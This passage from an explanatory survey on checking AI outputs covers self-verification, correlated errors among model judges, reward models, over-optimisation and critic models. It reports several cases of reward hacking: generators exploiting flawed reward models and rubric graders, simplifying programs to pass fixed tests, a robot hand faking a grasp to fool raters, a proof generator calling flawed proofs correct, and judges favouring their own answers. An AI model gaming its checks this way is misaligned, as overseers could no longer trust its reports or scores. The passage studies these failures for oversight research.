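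Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in a school mathematics test and scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for the Qwen-1.5 family of models when they kept only answers that scored at least 8. Size is the number of adjustable values in the network, in billions.

| Size | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% |
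| 4 | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% |

The smallest model gained nothing from its own verdicts, and the largest removed about 15 percent of the errors it could have removed. Song and colleagues say that the relative gap rises steadily with the computation used in training, and here it does except for a dip at 7 billion parameters. The pattern was absent in the versions of Qwen tuned for conversation. The form of the question also mattered. When the 14-billion-parameter model labelled answers "Correct" or "Incorrect" without giving an explanation, and kept those it rated most likely to be correct, its accuracy could fall by more than 5 points.

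On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking adds little. This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models learn to check facts before they can produce them. The results may differ because the wrong answers in Song and colleagues' test were the model's own guesses, which it is likely to rate as plausible.

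Even on Sudoku puzzles with four rows and four columns, self-checking helped only the largest Qwen-2 model. Its accuracy rose from 8.8 to 25.8 percent, while the 7-billion-parameter model stayed at about 2 percent. Complexity theory might suggest otherwise, since Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but that doesn't help a model that can't carry out the check.

### Why repeated self-improvement runs out

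If filtering improves a model's answers, developers can train the model on the filtered answers and then repeat the process. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen models. The gap shrank almost to nothing within two or three rounds, at about the same rate regardless of model size.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) offers an explanation called sharpening. A model can score its own answers, for example by its confidence in each, and sharpening is any process that shifts the model towards answers it scores highly. This can help because the model may have "hidden knowledge", meaning it would score a good answer highly but rarely produces it. There are far too many possible answers to score them all, so training does the search in advance, and the model later produces its high-scoring answers directly.

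Once a model nearly always gives the answers that it scores most highly, filtering its answers by those scores removes almost nothing. No step in the process detects when a high-scoring answer is wrong.

Sharpening can even destroy useful knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 10 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and it scores the wrong one higher. Before sharpening, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of including the right answer, and a better checker could pick it out. Afterwards, the model almost never gives the right answer. Song and colleagues saw this pattern in a model that, after a few rounds, was more likely to succeed in one or a few attempts but less likely to succeed at least once in many.

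The loss occurred when the 72-billion-parameter model filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, because the larger model also approved some of the wrong ones. It didn't occur when the answers were filtered using ground truth.

### Mistakes a model makes every time

A model checking its own work can correct a mistake it makes on a minority of attempts, or an answer that breaks a condition it can test. It can't correct a mistake that it makes on nearly every attempt and also overlooks during review.

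*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined such mistakes in medicine, using eight answers to each question. On three sets of questions, all eight answers agreed more than half the time, and between 13 and 22 percent of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous verdicts it was tried on.

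Asking for more doubt did not help, but providing documents with evidence against the answer did. These documents overturned 14 to 26.5 percent of the wrong unanimous answers and only 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones, while irrelevant documents overturned 1 percent of the wrong ones. Even with the contrary evidence, about three quarters or more of the wrong answers were not overturned.

### Different models, same mistakes

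A different model is another source of new information. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt each of a set of computing tasks five times, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, choose among the attempts. A single attempt succeeded 83.1 percent of the time, and the chosen attempt 86.5 percent. Picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have given 92.1 percent, so the cheaper model achieved over a third of the possible gain.

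Averaging repeated verdicts from one checker reduces random variation but leaves any bias the verdicts share. In a separate test, Kwok and colleagues averaged 16 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of using one, and the share of comparisons it got right rose from 74.7 to 77.5 percent. Averaging verdicts from different models has the same limit, to the extent that the models make the same mistakes.

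*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models on a test with three wrong options per question, the average was 60 percent, against 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 models on a test with more options, it was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

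Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all of the questions and corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right. In its simplest form it is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of questions with four options. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3 percent, of the questions. If they instead agree on 80 percent, κ is 0.42, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that κ rose with capability, even when they compared only models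 from different developers.

Newer models show the same trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. Hossain and colleagues calculated this by marking each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlating each pair of judges' marks.

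A correlation of 0.56 between two judges' errors removes most of the value of a second opinion. When each judge is wrong on 8 percent of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64 percent, and the answers they agree on are wrong 0.75 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8 percent of questions, and the answers they agree on are wrong 5.1 percent of the time. The second judge then misses about 60 percent of the first judge's errors, even though it is right on 92 percent of all questions.

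Part of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. When a key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such cases make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors as its real errors become rarer. This probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because models' errors are also correlated in forecasting, which has no such answer key. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events cause all forecasters to make errors, but that applies to people too.

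Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group of models fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3 percent of one mix of questions. A standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted only 0.11 percent.

When models share errors, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

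Others are more hopeful about votes across models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that such votes can outperform checkers trained to judge reasoning if the models' errors are different enough. Mixing strong and weak models is one way to get different errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, but the small models were wrong much more often. On one set of questions, a vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for just the three leading models from different companies. On a set about safety, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did better, with 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent.

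### Preferring its own work

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will also overrate that model. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's. It also underrated models more accurate than the judge.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

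A judge is more similar to itself than to any other model, and Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges favoured their own output. In Song and colleagues' experiment, every model gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score, even though several of the models were wrong more often than right. Shared errors could explain these high marks, since a model may fail to see its own mistakes, but the models could also have favoured their own style or tended to give any answer high marks.

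## Reward models

Developers train a reward model when they can't write a test for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. The redundancy objection is especially strong here, because the generator could have learned from the same data as the reward model.

### From human comparisons to a trained generator

First, people read a question with two answers and choose the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.

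They then fit a reward model, adjusting it until its scores predict people's choices as well as possible, according to the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time.

Finally, developers train the generator by reinforcement learning. The generator writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original generator. This distance is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

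Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones.

### The objection from information

The reward model learned people's preferences from the comparisons. Processing data can't add information about their source, according to a theorem called the data-processing inequality. The answers the generator writes during reinforcement learning add no information about people's preferences either, because the reward model labels them. Why not train the generator on the comparisons directly?

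Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues first made this objection precise in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). In their analysis, any generator can act as an implicit reward model by scoring each answer with the logarithm of its probability. They proved that training a generator directly on comparisons produces the same generator as training a reward model on those comparisons and then training the generator against it. This holds for any number of comparisons, provided that the available reward models and generators can express the same scoring rules and that each method finds its exact optimum.

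For example, suppose a text has only two possible summaries, A and B, and people prefer A 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher than B by ln 4, or about 1.39 points. The theorem assumes a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards variety, so the best generator writes each summary with a probability proportional to e^score, which means it writes A four times as often as B. Direct training selects the generator whose own probabilities best predict people's choices, and produces the same ratio.

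The basic theorem leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original generator. A second version includes the penalty but also assumes that the available generators can express the ideal solution.

### Why the longer route can still win

Swamy and colleagues then compared the two routes on writing summaries, using Pythia, a family of small language models. Both routes used the same starting model, comparisons, training method (DPO) and settings. On the two-stage route, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and DPO used the top and bottom ones as a new comparison. GPT-4o judged the results.

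The two-stage route did better by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly the same when the researchers used smaller shares of the data. The reward model could also improve a generator that had already trained directly on the same comparisons, and it helped more than a second round of direct training did.

The researchers considered five explanations before proposing their own.

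| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the generator's own answers is more useful than feedback on older ones | The feedback came from a reward model that had learned only from the older ones |
| Direct training fails to keep the generator close to the original | Both routes used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| Extra labelled answers make the search easier, as extra digits do in a Sudoku | Nearly tripling the number of texts barely helped |
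| Reward models make better use of varied data | A reward model still improved a directly trained generator when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also better on familiar ones, which this doesn't explain |

Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute, but their own explanation is that a good reward is often simpler to learn than the behaviour that maximises it. In their example of a maze, a model can learn what counts as success by comparing a few routes that reach the exit with routes that don't. To learn the behaviour directly, it would need examples of which way to turn at every point. Reinforcement learning can find the turns using the simpler rule, so it only has to consider generators that are optimal for some simple reward.

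If the two classes are equivalent, there are as many reward models to search through as generators, but Swamy and colleagues answer that neural networks tend to find simple functions first, even when they could express complicated ones. Turning a reward into a generator is also much harder than the reverse, because it takes reinforcement learning rather than just a logarithm. A model that learns to score answers by its own probability of writing them is therefore already solving the harder problem.

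If this is right, the gap should disappear when the behaviour is as simple as the reward. The researchers tested this by asking for two-word summaries, with GPT-4o supplying the preferences, and the two-stage route gained only about 1 point. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A checker can compute this reward only if it has the reference summaries, and any model that has them can copy them out. The reward model brought no gain in this test. A further round of direct training helped slightly, so the generator still had room to improve.

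These results fit the explanation without proving it. Nobody measured how complex the rewards and generators were, and the experiments covered one kind of task with small models. Razin and colleagues showed with their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate. They also offer another reason why separate reward models are more accurate than a model that scores answers by how likely it is to write them. The latter's scores depend heavily on the exact words, so raising the score of one answer may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.

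This could also explain the results of the two tests. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L scores exact word matches. The tests therefore don't show whether the gap disappears because the behaviour has become simpler or because sensitivity to wording is no longer a handicap.

Theory gives firmer support to the claim that rewards can be easier to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a reward that depends on only k of an answer's d features. With n comparisons, the error of direct training is at least proportional to d/n, while a suitable reward model can reduce it to about k log d / n. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, k log d is about 92, so the reward model needs roughly a hundredth as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

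Shi and colleagues also found cases in which direct training is better. If the available reward models can't express people's real preferences but the generators can express the ideal behaviour, training through a reward model gives a worse result even with unlimited data. In practice, the advantage of two stages may be small. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) started from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Direct training raised this to 60.3. Reinforcement learning with most reasonably good reward models did about as well, and the best run did better.

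The objection from information is therefore correct that a reward model adds no information, but the reward model may still be useful. The number of comparisons is limited, and a generator may need more of them than a reward model does to learn the same preferences. Wherever this gap in training data exists, premise 3 of the redundancy objection is false.

### Optimising against the checker

Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for any answer with a high score, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. Such answers become more common as training continues, a problem researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

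*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect on models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They treated its scores as ground truth and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. They then optimised generators against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which leaves the generator unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n answers.

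With enough optimisation, the true score rose at first and then fell, even though the small reward model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the true gain with the formulas

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original generator's. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

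Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point better than average, but higher scores still predict better answers. For quality to fall, the errors have to grow as the answers become less like those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep raising its scores as answers get longer. Gao and colleagues had seen generators become far too wordy in other experiments.

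Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

### Newer checkers, similar failures

Learned reward models still have this weakness. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to write biographies that a fixed reward model would score highly. In four-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts fell from 69.6 to 65.4 percent. In eight-sentence biographies, it rose from 65.3 to 72.3 percent, but it reached 86.7 percent with training that checked every fact.

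Their results for code were mixed too. Training against a fixed reward model lowered one model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 91.5 to 89.0 percent, a loss of only four problems. The model's average over all the benchmarks rose slightly, but the average fell for a less polished version of the same model.

Some developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. A language model grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models this way on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They compared the graders' verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training.

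On answers from the untrained model, the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the three judges on 83 percent of the medical criteria. Among the criteria for which the generator newly gained credit during training, the share that all three judges rejected rose from 39 percent at first to 65 percent by the end. The generator often gained this credit by satisfying only one half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, so a better checker reduced the problem without removing it.

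The weak grader's own scores kept rising, so they gave no warning. The researchers found a useful sign in the generator's probabilities instead. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. Training narrowed this difference for a while, but with the weak grader the narrowing stopped at roughly the time the three judges' scores peaked. Developers could stop training at that point without consulting a better judge, although the researchers needed the judges to show that the sign was reliable.

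A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. After medical training with the stronger grader, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and listing everything an answer should avoid is much harder. Checking the grader more carefully wouldn't have fixed this, because the fault was in the rubric.

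Two recent methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

Automatic tests can fail in the same way. Wu and colleagues had a second model write tests meant to make the generator's programs fail. The share of these tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds when the second model was kept fixed, but stayed above 39 percent when it was trained alongside the generator.

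The generator that faced the fixed test writer did no better in the end than the other, scoring 92.1 percent on HumanEval against 93.3, a difference of two problems. This suggests that the share did not fall simply because the programs contained fewer errors. According to Wu and colleagues, the fixed test writer kept producing slight variations on earlier tests, and the generator learned to pass them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing them.

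### A good filter can be a bad teacher

A checker's true and false acceptance rates describe its verdicts on outputs from a particular source. Rates measured beforehand still apply when the checker is used to filter outputs, because filtering doesn't change the generator. They may not apply after the generator is trained on the checker's verdicts, because training shifts its outputs toward whatever the checker overrates.

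Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to a kind of bad answer that the generator writes once in 1,000 attempts. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers selects a bad one only 1.6 percent of the time, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 does so 63 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator whenever it writes such an answer, so the generator can end up writing nothing else. Testing the reward model on the original generator's answers would barely reveal the flaw.

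Filtering is safer here mainly because it usually stops earlier. Generating thousands of answers to every question takes a lot of compute, while training can continue for as long as the scores rise. Gao and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning and best-of-n filtering reached the same reward-model score, their true scores were fairly similar, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

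Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness for choosing among answers and for reinforcement learning. Their benchmark mostly measures how often a reward model picks the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 answers. But the scores predicted little about the results of 17 reinforcement learning runs. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well for training the generator, as long as they suited it.

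Some of the top-scoring reward models worked poorly for training a generator. This happened when developers had built the reward model from a different model than the generator, or had trained it on different kinds of questions. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a successful reward model to their own generator, rather than reuse the reward model itself.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also disputes that accuracy is enough, and finds that the spread of scores matters too, a result Malik and colleagues cite. A reward model that ranks ten answers correctly but gives them all nearly the same score works perfectly as a filter, but it gives the generator little to learn from.

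### More labels and fresh labels

The obvious remedy for a flawed reward model is more comparisons, but they help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the average gain in quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence from the original generator, σ is the spread in the quality of possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given question. Increasing K helps only until it reaches about log(pM), and beyond that it risks over-optimisation. Each further unit of useful divergence therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

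The objection from information is right that the limit applies however developers use the comparisons, with or without a reward model. A reward model can help a generator get closer to the limit, but it can't raise it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well. A large reward model supplied the labels instead of people, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a generator.

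Their proof assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance. Developers can instead train the generator for a while, ask people to compare its latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives

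R = k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so retraining adds βd log k to the gain. It leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't remove the loss from random errors in the scores. In experiments with repeated retraining, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that over-optimisation tended to shrink from one round to the next, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences.

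Defenders of reward models can deny premise 5 of the regress objection, that only models check models, because the scores are derived from human judgements. But people judged only the answers they saw. Once training has made the generator's answers very different from those, the scores depend on how the reward model extrapolates to answers nobody has judged. Collecting new human comparisons and training the reward model on them bases the scores on human judgement again, until the generator's answers change too much.

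But the new labels have to be right. When Wu and colleagues replaced the verdicts in their biography experiment with random ones, the generator became slightly less accurate than it had been before training. Consistent human errors can be worse, because each new reward model learns them more precisely. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. More labels from the people it had fooled would have reinforced this behaviour. Recursive reward modelling is meant to reduce such errors by having models help people judge.

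## Critique by a second model

Critique relies on many flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A critic model names specific flaws in an output, and a person or another model then decides whether each flaw is real. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) suggested this for large programs written by models, where people would miss many of the bugs.

This splits the checker's work into finding flaws and judging them. Finding a flaw may take as much skill as writing the program, so a strong model does it. Judging a flaw that has already been found takes less skill, so a person or a weaker model can do it. Human graders show a similar difference between finding and judging errors. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people with olympiad experience marked more than 5,000 proofs from language models, about a tenth of them twice. The graders disagreed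 on 9.6 percent of the proofs marked twice, mostly because one of them had overlooked an error. They also received lists of possible faults from the model o4-mini, and reported that these made them faster and better at finding errors.

Critique offers a way to reject premise 2 of the redundancy objection, that catching an error requires knowing the correct output, but only for the judge. Someone who sees a program crash on an empty list can tell that it is wrong without knowing how to fix it. The critic may well need to know the correct output, and it is often the same model as the generator. In that case it could do the generator's job, but the judge would still need some way to find the flaws in the new output.

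### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise what a text says about a given topic and to criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model. They found about 50 percent more flaws with the critiques, in about the same time.

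Assisted readers might simply have accepted more bad criticism. To test this, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Readers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent of the time with it. The summary writers judged 71 percent of the criticisms from assisted readers to be valid, compared with 73 percent from unassisted readers, so most of the gain was real. But assisted readers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also easy enough for people to do alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that they can't do alone.

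Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model, using the quality of the summary that each procedure produced.

| Ability | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Generating | The model writes one summary |
| Discriminating | The model writes two and keeps the one it rates less likely to contain a flaw |
| Critiquing | The model writes two and criticises both, and the one with the less serious valid criticism wins, according to a person |

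Discriminating and critiquing both gave better results than generating, except on tasks that a model couldn't do at all. On summaries, discriminating also did better than critiquing, and the gap was about as large for big models as for small ones. The models could apparently tell that some summaries were poor without naming a flaw that a person would accept. Part of the gap may have a harmless cause, since a model might recognise a careless writer's style without knowing of any particular mistake. Leike called the gap surprisingly small in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, but worried that it didn't shrink as models grew.

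On addition and reading comprehension, critiquing did better than discriminating. A program with access to the right answers judged the critiques in these tests, so a model could guess at a flaw and rely on the program to reject bad guesses. The advantage therefore came partly from having a reliable judge. When Saunders and colleagues had a model judge critiques of honest and misleading summaries, it picked the honest summary less often than a model that only rated each summary for flaws. Generating more critiques narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

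Critiques can also reveal problems that human verdicts miss. Suppose many programs share a security weakness that nobody has discovered. People will label these programs safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels will do the same. But a critic that has learned what kinds of reports people confirm might describe the weakness, and people could then check that it exists.

### Invented flaws

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code from ChatGPT. Raters can't easily tell whether a critique has missed something, so the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used it to train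 CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could still beat the models.

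The critics also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. A judge that relies on such a report rejects good code, which lowers the true acceptance rate. If the critic misses a bug, the false acceptance rate rises. Reducing both problems at once is hard. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT produce 28 candidate critiques of each program, and selected the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for every passage it flagged. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques were longer and found more real bugs, but also contained more false or trivial complaints.

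Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as its own, with fewer invented bugs. They often deleted its comments, so they did more than approve them. But their critiques still contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those of contractors working alone.

The researchers also tried CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless. Most of these answers didn't involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people who saw its critique confirmed a serious problem in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, a second rater judged "flawless" answers similarly poor 6 percent of the time. Because the 24 percent figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, the difference between the two rates doesn't measure only how much critiques help people see flaws.

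### Critics in everyday use

OpenAI has since built a reviewer that can read a whole software project and run its code. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they accept some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments with a high value of

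P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 21 percent chance of being right. If checking takes half an hour, the chance has to be above 57 percent. So even a mediocre critic is useful if people can check its reports quickly.

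The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote alone. Of these comments, 46 percent led to a code change, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written code. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so the model can evidently find real problems in its own work. The reviewer also found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, which is further evidence against premise 3 of the redundancy objection.

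However, cutting the reviewer's computation hurt its performance more on Codex's code than on human code. Shared errors are one possible reason. The test can't measure them fully because it includes only bugs that an earlier reviewing model had found, which excludes any bug that both models overlook.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs and then check their findings to remove false alarms. People decide whether to approve the changes. The system finds problems in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, although some may have ignored wrong comments without marking them. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's code changes with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after the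 company adopted the system.

Critics can also reduce the number of checks needed in training by choosing what to check. In their biography experiment, Wu and colleagues had a critic name one fact it predicted was wrong, and an external validator checked that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact was wrong, the critic earned the reward; otherwise, the generator did. In eight-sentence biographies, 88.9 percent of the facts were correct after this training, compared with 86.7 percent after training that checked every fact. Training with the critic needed about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000.

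### Who checks the critic?

If a person confirms each flaw the critic reports, it doesn't matter whether anything has checked the critic, contrary to premise 4 of the regress objection. But training can require far more critiques than people have time to read.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to solve this problem for mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had experts score proofs from an earlier model as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for a fatal flaw. They then trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to describe a proof's flaws and predict the experts' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts'.

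If the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier earns the full reward for also giving it 0, even if it invented the flaw it describes. So experts also graded the verifier's reports on whether the flaws existed and justified the score. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to give these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by them. The meta-verifier's average grade for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from the meta-verifier, so the real improvement may be smaller.

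Next, the researchers trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded honest assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × grade of the assessment

The table shows the most that the generator can earn in each case.

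| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't repair a proof gets a higher reward for reporting the flaws than for hiding them, provided the verifier would detect them. If the verifier accepts a wrong proof, the generator gets the full reward for claiming that the proof is correct.

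As the generator improved, its flaws became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Experts supplied the labels at first, with the verifier's help. Later the researchers automated the process:

1. The verifier writes many independent reports on each proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines every report of a flaw several times, and the report counts only if most of these examinations confirm it.
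3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score that any report gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no genuine flaw turns up in any report, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. They say it can work because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one and because repeated readings catch more flaws. For example, if each reading has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, 64 readings will all miss it about 0.1 percent of the time.

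But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw at all, more readings don't help. A proof with such a flaw gets a label of 1, and training rewards the next verifier for passing it. The generator therefore isn't trained to avoid these flaws. The meta-verifier doesn't fix this, because it checks only whether the flaws that the verifier reports are real, which leaves the repeated readings as the only protection against missed flaws.

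People outside the loop wrote the grading criteria, scored the first proofs and reports, and judged the final competition results. They also make mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated from how often graders disagreed that each one misjudges about 5 percent of proofs.

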